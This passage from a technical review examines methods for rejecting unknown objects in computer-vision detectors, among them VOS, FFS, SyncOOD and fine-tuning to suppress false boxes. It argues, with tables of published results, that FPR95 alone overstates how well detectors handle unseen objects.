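Most of this gain is possible without the flow. Kumar and colleagues also tested a version of VOS that discards any outlier more likely under another class than under its own. This version reduced FPR95 to 45.59 percent on COCO and 47.96 percent on OpenImages, more than 60 percent of the way from VOS to FFS, but took 7.38 hours to train, compared with 2.18 hours for FFS and 2.43 for VOS.

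The choice of flow also matters. Kumar and colleagues tried four designs on COCO and chose Glow, which performed best. Two of the others had an FPR95 of about 48 percent, no better than VOS. Since COCO is also a test set, part of FFS's advantage there may come from this selection, though the OpenImages result is less susceptible to this effect.

### Known objects replaced by generated ones

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?*, make artificial unknown objects as pictures. Their method, SyncOOD, edits ordinary training photographs:

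1. GPT-4, a language model, suggests objects that are similar to a known class in size and use but are not on the training list. For "person", the suggestions might include a mannequin, a scarecrow and a puppet. Liu and colleagues remove suggestions that match the test categories.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints the new object into the box of a known object and leaves the rest of the photograph alone.
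3. SAM, a segmentation model, finds the outline of the new object, which gives a tighter box. The program discards objects whose new box overlaps too little with the old one.
4. The trained detector computes feature vectors for the original and the new object. The program keeps the pair only if the vectors are similar, but not so similar that the edit probably failed.
5. A network with three layers learns to tell the new objects from known ones.

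The detector does not change, so its mAP stays the same. SAFE also trains only a small separate network, but on photographs with altered pixels.

With VOC as known data, SyncOOD had an FPR95 of 36.44 percent on COCO and 13.34 percent on OpenImages. Liu and colleagues ran SAFE on the same detector and got 50.86 and 23.60 percent. When they attached SyncOOD to a detector trained with VOS, FPR95 fell slightly, to 34.97 and 11.25 percent. On COCO, however, SyncOOD on an ordinary detector had an AUROC of 86.52 percent, lower than VOS's 88.70 percent.

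The surroundings of the new object seem to matter most. When Liu and colleagues generated whole new pictures of the same kinds of object, FPR95 on COCO rose to 51.99 percent. A network trained on such pictures can tell the two groups apart by their backgrounds and may learn little about the objects. Removing either the similarity check or the SAM step raised FPR95 by only about three points. The number of pictures hardly mattered, as FPR95 was 37.82 percent with 2,000 pictures and 36.70 percent with 14,000.

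SyncOOD and SAFE both do far better on OpenImages than on COCO. They learn from very different artificial examples, but both use features from several layers of the detector. VOS, which uses only the last layers, shows no such gap. The gap therefore probably comes from the multi-layer features, which may respond to differences in how the two collections were processed.

The following table compares the four methods.

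| Method | Artificial unknowns | What trains | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | Unlikely feature vectors from one Gaussian per class | Detector and a small network on the energy | Changed |
| STUD | Averaged features of unlabelled regions in video frames | Detector and a logistic classifier on the energy | Changed |
| FFS | Unlikely feature vectors from a normalising flow | Detector, flow and a classifier on the energy | Changed |
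| SyncOOD | Photographs with generated objects | A separate three-layer classifier | Unchanged |

### Fine-tuning so that no box appears

All four methods let the detector draw a box on a moose and then try to reject it. Wu and colleagues want the detector to treat the moose as background from the start. Their procedure continues the training of an existing detector:

1. A language model suggests categories that resemble the known classes without belonging to them. Similar classes, such as cat and dog, can share suggestions.
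2. A program collects about 2,000 photographs of these categories from Caltech 256, a collection of object pictures. An open-vocabulary detector removes any that contain known objects.
3. The detector trains for 20 more passes over its original data and the new photographs. In the new photographs, every box it draws counts as a mistake, because the correct answer is background.
4. Wu and colleagues choose a version from these passes that removes many false boxes with little loss of mAP.

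They tested the detectors on their two cleaned sets of 1,000 photographs, one with objects similar to the known classes and one with very different objects. A perfect detector would draw no boxes on either set. The table gives the total number of boxes drawn on both sets before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning plus a nearest-neighbour filter that rejects some of the remaining boxes.

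| Detector | Known data | Before | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | BDD100K | 1,367 | 218 (−84%) | 127 (−91%) |
| YOLOv10 | VOC | 1,386 | 457 (−67%) | 194 (−86%) |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 4,210 | 636 (−85%) | 374 (−91%) |
| Faster R-CNN | VOC | 3,485 | 1,797 (−48%) | 963 (−72%) |
| RT-DETR | BDD100K | 4,365 | 1,393 (−68%) | 765 (−82%) |
| RT-DETR | VOC | 3,900 | 1,930 (−51%) | 856 (−78%) |

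Wu and colleagues' best-known figure, a 91 percent fall in false detections for YOLO on BDD100K, therefore includes the filter's effect. Fine-tuning alone achieved 84 percent, compared with 46 percent for the filter alone. The results for VOC are weaker with every detector.

Wu and colleagues report that this training lowers YOLO's mAP on BDD100K by about one percentage point. Their detailed results show a fall from 26.3 to 25.6. These figures do not include the effect of the filter, which would reject another 5 percent of known detections at the usual threshold.

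Faster R-CNN also needed a new rule that discards a region if background has the highest probability. Before any fine-tuning, this rule reduced mAP from 40.2 to 39.1 on VOC and from 26.4 to 25.2 on BDD100K. On VOC, recall fell from 69.7 to 64.6 percent, while precision rose from 54.4 to 69.5 percent. Dhamija and colleagues had warned that such a rule would also remove correct detections, and the drop in recall shows roughly how many it removed.

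mAP may understate what fine-tuning costs, because it covers all confidence levels, while Wu and colleagues counted false boxes at a fixed detection threshold of 0.25. If fine-tuning lowered the confidence of every object, known or not, many known objects would fall below 0.25 even if mAP stayed the same. Confidence did fall on unseen objects, from an average of 0.46 to 0.29 on the set of similar objects. Wu and colleagues report that recall barely changed for small and heavily hidden known objects, which is reassuring. A more direct test would adjust the threshold until both versions of the detector found the same number of known objects, and then count the false boxes.

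The new photographs do not have to resemble the known classes closely. When Wu and colleagues used the candidate categories with names most similar to those of the known classes, boxes on the set of similar objects fell from 770 to 143, and mAP fell from 26.3 to 24.6. With the least similar names, boxes fell to 226 and mAP only to 25.2.

Fine-tuning can also correct a specific mistake that an engineer has found. A driving detector drew more than 1,000 pedestrian boxes on photographs of horses. After it was fine-tuned with 100 other horse photographs, it drew roughly 300. In a separate test, fine-tuning with 64 photographs removed more than 60 percent of the false boxes on horses, and using 200 removed more than 80 percent.

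Some errors remained after both fine-tuning and the filter. YOLO still labelled a white tiger cub as a cat, a monkey on grass as a bird and a clothed bear sculpture as a person. The monkey error suggests that the detector partly relies on the background. Wu and colleagues' maps of feature activity support this, since activity in many false bird boxes was strongest on the vegetation.

Removing the box means the object is ignored, and whether that is an improvement depends on the use. VOS would leave a box marked as unknown, which a car's planning software could still treat as an obstacle. FPR95 does not count the boxes that fine-tuning removes as successes, and it can get worse if the remaining boxes are the hardest to reject.

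### Published results on VOC

The table lists selected FPR95 figures, published from 2022 to 2025, for detectors with VOC as known data. Methods not listed may have lower figures. "Original" means the COCO and OpenImages photographs that Du and colleagues selected, in that order. "Similar and different" means Wu and colleagues' two cleaned sets.

| Year | Method | Detector | Additional data or models | Unknown photographs | FPR95 (%) |
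|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Energy score | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | None | Original | 56.89 / 58.69 |
| 2022 | VOS | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | None | Original | 47.53 / 51.33 |
| 2022 | VOS | Faster R-CNN, RegNetX-4.0 | None | Original | 47.77 / 48.33 |
| 2022 | SAFE | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | None | Original | 47.40 / 20.06 |
| 2022 | SAFE | Faster R-CNN, RegNetX-4.0 | None | Original | 36.32 / 17.69 |
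| 2023 | FFS | Faster R-CNN, RegNetX-4.0 | None | Original | 44.15 / 45.08 |
| 2024 | SyncOOD | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | GPT-4, Stable Diffusion, SAM | Original | 36.44 / 13.34 |
| 2024 | SyncOOD | Faster R-CNN trained with VOS | GPT-4, Stable Diffusion, SAM | Original | 34.97 / 11.25 |
| 2025 | RUNA | Unchanged detector, boxes scored by CLIP | CLIP | Original | 30.67 / 26.07 |
| 2025 | Mahalanobis distance | RT-DETR | None | Montoya and colleagues' four cleaned sets | 10.8 to 42.4 |
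| 2025 | Nearest neighbour | YOLOv10, fine-tuned | Caltech 256 | Similar and different | 56.75 / 60.31 |
| 2025 | Nearest neighbour | Faster R-CNN, fine-tuned | Caltech 256 | Similar and different | 59.12 / 42.45 |
| 2025 | Nearest neighbour | RT-DETR, fine-tuned | Caltech 256 | Similar and different | 40.04 / 48.65 |

Liu and colleagues' comparison includes two more methods that create outliers in feature space. SR-VAE, which uses a variational autoencoder, has an FPR95 of 42.17 percent on COCO and 46.26 percent on OpenImages. DFDD, which uses a diffusion model, has an FPR95 of 41.34 percent on COCO and 44.52 percent on OpenImages.

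The high figures for the fine-tuned detectors come from different photographs and cover only the boxes that remained after fine-tuning, so they do not show that detectors have become worse. Wu and colleagues' corresponding figures for BDD100K are less reliable, because the values for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR are identical to four decimal places for all seven scores they tested. At least one set is almost certainly a copying error.

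Even on the original photographs, a gap of three or four points between two papers may not show that one method is better. Kumar and colleagues' run of VOS was 4.4 points worse on OpenImages than the published average for the same backbone, and Liu and colleagues' run of SAFE was about 3.5 points worse than its published results on both sets. It is therefore uncertain whether FFS improves on VOS on COCO, but SyncOOD's lead over VOS is too large to be explained by such differences between runs.

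## What a low FPR95 does and does not show

With VOC as known data and OpenImages photographs as unknown data, FPR95 was 58.69 percent for the energy score and 11.25 percent for SyncOOD on a detector trained with VOS. It is tempting to conclude that the newer system handles unseen objects well. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The detector draws boxes on unseen objects, since FPR95 covers only boxes.
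- The boxes on unknown images lie on the unseen objects, and not on a wall next to them.
- The detectors in a comparison draw roughly the same boxes.
- Researchers agree on what counts as an unseen object.

### Unseen objects without boxes

Du and colleagues' ordinary models drew no boxes on 27 to 59 percent of the unknown images, so in the worst case FPR95 covers only about 40 percent of them. Montoya and colleagues found slightly lower shares, 24 to 54 percent, for the versions trained with VOS.

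Labels for individual objects give a better measure than shares of pictures. Each labelled unseen object has one of three outcomes: the rejection method flags its box as unknown, the method accepts its box with a known label, or no box overlaps the object enough. Montoya and colleagues published the shares of flagged and accepted objects, and the remainder is the share that the detector missed. The table shows this remainder in percent, with softmax confidence as the rejection score. "Near" photographs show objects, such as zebras, that resemble a VOC class, and "far" photographs do not.

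| Known data | Unknown photographs | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | COCO, near | 56 | 57 | 76 |
| VOC | COCO, far | 80 | 76 | 93 |
| VOC | OpenImages, near | 66 | 66 | 69 |
| VOC | OpenImages, far | 87 | 83 | 84 |
| BDD100K | COCO | 95 | 94 | 73 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 96 | 95 | 83 |

The figures vary by up to about six points between rejection scores even though the boxes are the same, perhaps because some objects have more than one box. Every detector still ignored more than half of the labelled unseen objects in every set.

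A lower detection threshold would produce more boxes. Montoya and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold with unseen objects in mind, instead of setting it for the best performance on known ones. FPR95 might not change as a result. Suppose a detector boxes 10 of 100 camels, and the rejection method flags five and accepts five. With a lower threshold, the detector boxes 40, and the method flags 20 and accepts 20. FPR95 is 50 percent in both cases, but with the lower threshold the system finds four times as many camels and mislabels four times as many.

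Training can also change how many unseen objects get boxes. *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* shows pictures in which VOS misses bags, stalls and surfboards, and attributes such misses to training that suppresses unseen objects along with the background. Its own method, UnSniffer, learns a separate score for whether a box contains any object, known or not. The target score is 1 for boxes that fit a known object well. For boxes that cover only part of a known object, or are much too large for it, training pushes the score below a fixed limit. Boxes that barely overlap any known object are not used to train the score, so training does not directly penalise a high score on an unlabelled lamp. The method assumes that unseen objects look enough like known ones for the score to work on them too.

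### Boxes that miss the unseen object

When a driving detector misses the camels in a picture but reports a car somewhere else, a method that rejects the car box improves its FPR95, even though the system still has not located a camel.

Montoya and colleagues therefore add measures that compare boxes with labelled objects. Let T be the number of unseen objects that the system correctly flags as unknown, M the number that it gives a known label, and I the number that it ignores. Let W be the number of flagged boxes that match no labelled unseen object. Then

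unknown precision = T / (T + W),

unknown recall = T / (T + M + I),

normalised open-set error = M / (T + M + I).

The normalised open-set error is the absolute open-set error divided by the number of labelled unseen objects.

Suppose a test has 100 unseen objects. The detector draws boxes on 40 of them and another 20 boxes elsewhere. The rejection method flags 25 of the 40 and 10 of the 20. Unknown precision is 25/35, or 71 percent, unknown recall is 25 percent, and normalised open-set error is 15 percent. FPR95 is 25/60, or 42 percent, because the method accepts 15 boxes on objects and 10 elsewhere. If the test had another 300 unseen objects and the detector drew no boxes on them, FPR95 would still be 42 percent, but unknown recall would fall to about 6 percent.

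Montoya and colleagues split the VOC version's photographs into near and far by sorting them by category and then checking them by hand. Near categories include zebras (which resemble horses), foxes (dogs), leopards (cats), laptops (televisions) and beds (sofas). There are 2,082 near photographs and 2,117 far ones. The 3,568 photographs for the driving detectors form a third group, called "farther", because their CLIP similarity to the known data is even lower. This group also uses different detectors and training data, so similarity alone may not explain a difference between far and farther results.

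The table gives results in percent for Faster R-CNN with the energy score.

| Known data | Unknown photographs | FPR95 | Unknown precision | Unknown recall | Normalised open-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | COCO, near | 45.5 | 75.9 | 24.8 | 16.0 |
| VOC | COCO, far | 56.2 | 66.3 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| VOC | OpenImages, near | 57.9 | 73.6 | 15.2 | 18.1 |
| VOC | OpenImages, far | 52.6 | 70.1 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
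| BDD100K | COCO, farther | 64.4 | 22.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages, farther | 60.3 | 22.1 | 3.4 | 0.6 |

Unknown recall falls by more than half from near to far objects in both collections, while FPR95 rises by 11 points on COCO and falls by 5 on OpenImages. Averaged over detectors, the systems correctly identified about 14 percent of near objects. For farther objects, they identified about 3 percent with scores that use the detector's outputs and about 9 percent with scores that use only its features.

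Montoya and colleagues describe FPR95 inconsistently. In the main text they write that it barely distinguishes near from far photographs, but in the appendix they write that it generally improves with distance. The appendix's claim fits feature-based scores on the driving detectors, some of which have a very low FPR95, but not the energy score in the table.

Near objects are also mislabelled more often. Montoya and colleagues conclude that they are easier to confuse with known objects, but their figures suggest the main reason is that the detector boxes a larger share of them. On COCO, Faster R-CNN boxed about 41 percent of near objects and 20 percent of far ones. Among the boxed objects, the energy score accepted 39 percent of the near ones and 50 percent of the far ones. On OpenImages, it accepted 54 percent of the near ones and 47 percent of the far ones. For RT-DETR with the Mahalanobis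 distance, the shares were 4 percent for near and 10 percent for far on COCO, and about 19 percent for both on OpenImages. Near objects are therefore not consistently harder to reject once they are boxed. FPR95 is also a share of boxes, which explains why it changes so little between the splits.

The detector's training is a likely reason near objects get more boxes. Faster R-CNN learns to propose regions from examples of known objects, so a zebra should score well for the same reasons as a horse. Image classifiers have no such step, and near classes are usually harder for them. Montoya and colleagues also suspect that localisation makes near objects easier to find.

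A system can have a low FPR95 and still find few unseen objects. The lowest FPR95 in their study was 0.6 percent, for an RT-DETR trained on BDD100K and tested on OpenImages. The rejection method was deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which models the features of the known classes as a mixture of Gaussians. DDU's normalised open-set error was 0.0 percent, so it flagged practically every box on a labelled unseen object. Unknown recall was only 14.9 percent, because the detector had missed the other 85 percent or so of these objects, leaving DDU no boxes to flag for them. Unknown precision was 12.6 percent, so about seven of every eight flagged boxes matched no labelled unseen object.

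Unknown precision can also be misleading. With the VOC version of Faster R-CNN and far COCO photographs, the Mahalanobis distance had an unknown precision of 100 percent and an unknown recall of 0.1 percent. The boxes it flagged were all on unseen objects, but it flagged very few.

A system with a low FPR95 still tends to find more unseen objects than one with a high FPR95, but the exceptions can be large. Across all methods, detectors and image sets, Montoya and colleagues found correlations with absolute values of 0.56 to 0.70 between the older metrics (FPR95 and AUROC) and most of the newer ones, but no correlation with unknown precision.

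### Comparing detectors that draw different boxes

A detector with a lower FPR95 can make more errors than one with a higher FPR95. Take two invented detectors and run them on the same unknown photographs:

| Detector | Boxes | FPR95 | Accepted boxes | Rejected boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| B | 200 | 70% | 140 | 60 |

A looks much better by FPR95, but it gives a known label to nearly three times as many boxes as B does. B is preferable if the only aim is to avoid false reports of known objects. A may be preferable if the system also uses rejected boxes as warnings, because A produces ten times as many of them. How useful those warnings are depends on how many of the boxes lie on real objects.

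The comparison also has to include known objects. Each detector keeps 95 percent of its own correct detections of known objects, but one may have detected more of them than the other. If A correctly detects 8,000 of 10,000 known objects and B detects 6,000, A keeps 7,600 after the 5 percent loss and B keeps 5,700. B would then make fewer errors but also miss 1,900 more known objects than A.

VOS is a real example of this problem because it retrains the detector, which changes the boxes. The next table compares Faster R-CNN trained in the ordinary way with Faster R-CNN trained with VOS, using the energy score for both. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training first.

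| Known data | Unknown photographs | FPR95 | Unknown recall | Normalised open-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | COCO, near | 45.5 / 44.6 | 24.8 / 24.6 | 16.0 / 20.5 |
| VOC | COCO, far | 56.2 / 44.9 | 9.9 / 11.3 | 9.8 / 9.6 |
| BDD100K | OpenImages, farther | 60.3 / 38.5 | 3.4 / 5.6 | 0.6 / 0.6 |

On near COCO photographs, VOS has a slightly lower FPR95 but gives known labels to more of the unseen objects. On far COCO photographs, it lowers FPR95 by 11 points but barely changes the share of unseen objects given known labels. With the driving detector, it lowers FPR95 by 22 points and correctly flags more unseen objects, but again does not change that share. VOS therefore does little to reduce mislabelling on these three sets, despite its lower FPR95.

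These problems don't arise when two rejection methods score the same boxes from the same detector. Both keep the same share of the same known detections, and the method with the lower FPR95 accepts fewer boxes on the unknown images. For methods that change the detector, the number of boxes matters as much as FPR95. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning, for instance, succeeds by removing boxes before they are given a rejection score.

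### Defining an unseen object

The phrase "unseen object" may be too vague to support a test of whether a detector finds them. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, distinguish three tasks that researchers often treat as one:

- **OSOD-I:** The detector should find known objects without mistaking unseen ones for them.
- **OSOD-II:** It should find known objects and also every unseen object, of any kind, and label the latter "unknown".
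- **OSOD-III:** It should find known objects and also unseen ones from the same broader category, or super-class.

Hosoya and colleagues argue that OSOD-II is ill-posed. Any detector has to separate what it should report from what it should ignore. The training labels define this boundary for a fixed list of classes, but nothing defines it for objects of any kind. A car's tyre could be an object or just a part of the car, and the answer may depend on the application. COCO's photographs contain many things outside its 80 categories, and it is unclear how many of them a perfect detector should report.

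A super-class defines which unknown objects a detector should report. An app that recognises animal species should report an unfamiliar animal but not an unfamiliar chair. A driver-assistance system may need to detect traffic signs from a region that its training data did not cover. Once the super-class is set, testers can label every target and calculate average precision for unknown objects as well as known ones.

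Hosoya and colleagues built tests of this kind from animals and vehicles in OpenImages, 200 species of birds, and 400 types of traffic sign. For the birds, they trained on 150 species and treated the other 50 as unknown, using four different splits. They compared VOS and two other specialised methods with a simple baseline that uses an ordinary detector's class scores to label each box known or unknown. None of the methods performed well enough for practical use, and the specialised ones were no better than the baseline, or worse, at detecting unknown objects. Methods that score well on the usual metrics can offer little advantage when the unknown objects to be detected are clearly defined.

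Ammar and colleagues extend the idea to several super-classes with OpenImagesRoad, which contains 228,153 road photographs. Within each super-class, the more common classes are known and the rarer ones unknown, giving 50 known and 113 unknown classes in total. They remove parts of objects, such as clothing. Unlike tests that combine VOC and COCO, they also keep photographs with unknown objects out of training, so that the detector cannot learn to treat these objects as background.

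A clear definition narrows the test. To select road scenes, Ammar and colleagues excluded every photograph with an indoor object, including furniture. A driving system might need to handle a surprise such as a sofa that has fallen off a lorry, but no sofa could appear in this test. A super-class works well for traffic signs, where the engineer knows what sort of unfamiliar object to expect, but less well for obstacles in general.

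The argument against OSOD-II applies more to unknown recall than to FPR95. FPR95 fits OSOD-I better because it concerns wrong known labels and does not require the detector to find anything unseen. If a photograph contains no horse, a "horse" box on it is wrong whether or not a tyre counts as an object. A definition of "object" becomes essential when someone uses a low FPR95 as evidence that a system finds unseen objects.

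### Accepting or rejecting whole images

*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) argues against testing individual boxes for a related reason. It argues that testers cannot clearly separate an unseen object from background unless every pixel of the training data has a label. It also considers the usual unknown sets, of 1,000 to 2,000 images, too small.

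Their alternative, self-aware object detection, requires the system to accept or reject each image as a whole. If it accepts an image, its detections should be accurate and its confidence well calibrated. If it rejects one, a person can take over. The tests use 45,000 images with known objects, three artificially degraded copies of each (with fog, blur or noise, for example), and 110,000 images without known objects.

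Oksuz and colleagues score an image by subtracting each detection's confidence from 1 and averaging the three lowest results. With Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, this gave an AUROC of 94.1 percent. Adding up the results for all detections gave only 20.9 percent, probably because an image can have up to 100 detections, most of them noise.

This approach solves part of the problem of ignored objects. If a photograph shows only a moose and the detector finds nothing with much confidence, the image gets a high uncertainty and the system rejects it, as it should. But a moose among known objects can go unnoticed. Suppose a road photograph shows a moose and three cars, and the detector reports the cars with confidences of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. The image's uncertainty is 0.03, so the system will almost certainly accept it, whether the detector ignored the moose or called it a pedestrian with a confidence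 of 0.6. Görnhardt and colleagues make the general objection that one image may contain several objects that need separate decisions.

Most of the unknown images in the larger test set are also easy to tell apart from COCO's. For the same Faster R-CNN, AUROC was 83.7 percent on unknown images from Objects365 (a collection of everyday scenes), 97.6 percent on wildlife photographs and 99.8 percent on house numbers. The overall AUROC of 94.1 percent is the average of these three values, weighted by the number of images. This implies that between a quarter and slightly more than a third of the unknown images came from Objects365, and the rest from the two easier sources.

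Oksuz and colleagues black out the labelled objects in validation photographs and use these altered images as stand-ins for unknown ones. They then choose the threshold that best separates the altered images from the originals, rather than the one that accepts 95 percent of known images. Balanced accuracy, which combines performance on known and unknown images, was 87.7 percent with their threshold and 83.2 percent with the 95 percent rule.

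A detector that rejects unknown objects well can still score low overall. The best detector trained on COCO had a balanced accuracy of 88.9 percent in rejecting unknown objects. On a measure that combines accuracy and calibration, it scored only 41.7 percent on ordinary images with known objects and 29.6 percent on degraded ones. The study's overall score, the harmonic mean of these three figures, was 43.5 percent. FPR95 corresponds only to the rejection part of this score.

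### The case for keeping FPR95

Montoya and colleagues recommend using FPR95 alongside the object-based measures. Unknown precision and recall require a label on every unseen object, and neither COCO nor OpenImages has complete labels. Even COCO-Mixed, which *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* aimed to label fully, lacked many labels. If a VOC detector classifies an unlabelled lamp as a bottle and the rejection method flags the box as unknown, its unknown precision falls even though the method is right. FPR95 counts the same box as a success because it does not depend on object labels.

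Missing labels can make unknown precision look lower than it is. Some of the boxes counted in RT-DETR's 12.6 percent may lie on unseen objects that no annotator marked. But missing labels do not explain the ignored objects, because unknown recall covers only labelled objects. If a detector draws no box on a labelled camel, the camel counts as ignored.

FPR95 is also useful in itself as a measure of how well a method filters out boxes with wrong labels. For a camera that counts buses at a depot, a box wrongly labelled "bus" causes a miscount whether it lies on a moose or a wall. Ignored objects do no harm there, and nobody has to decide whether a tyre is an object. Three of the objections therefore don't apply to such a system, but the one about detectors that draw different boxes still does. The depot's engineers need to know the number of boxes as well as FPR95, because the count depends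 on how many false buses get through.

Rejection with a low FPR95 is a weaker defence for a car that has to avoid obstacles. Montoya and colleagues describe rejection methods as monitors, which check only the objects a detector has reported. In their test of RT-DETR on driving data, DDU was a nearly perfect monitor, but the car would have had no warning of about 85 percent of the labelled unseen objects.
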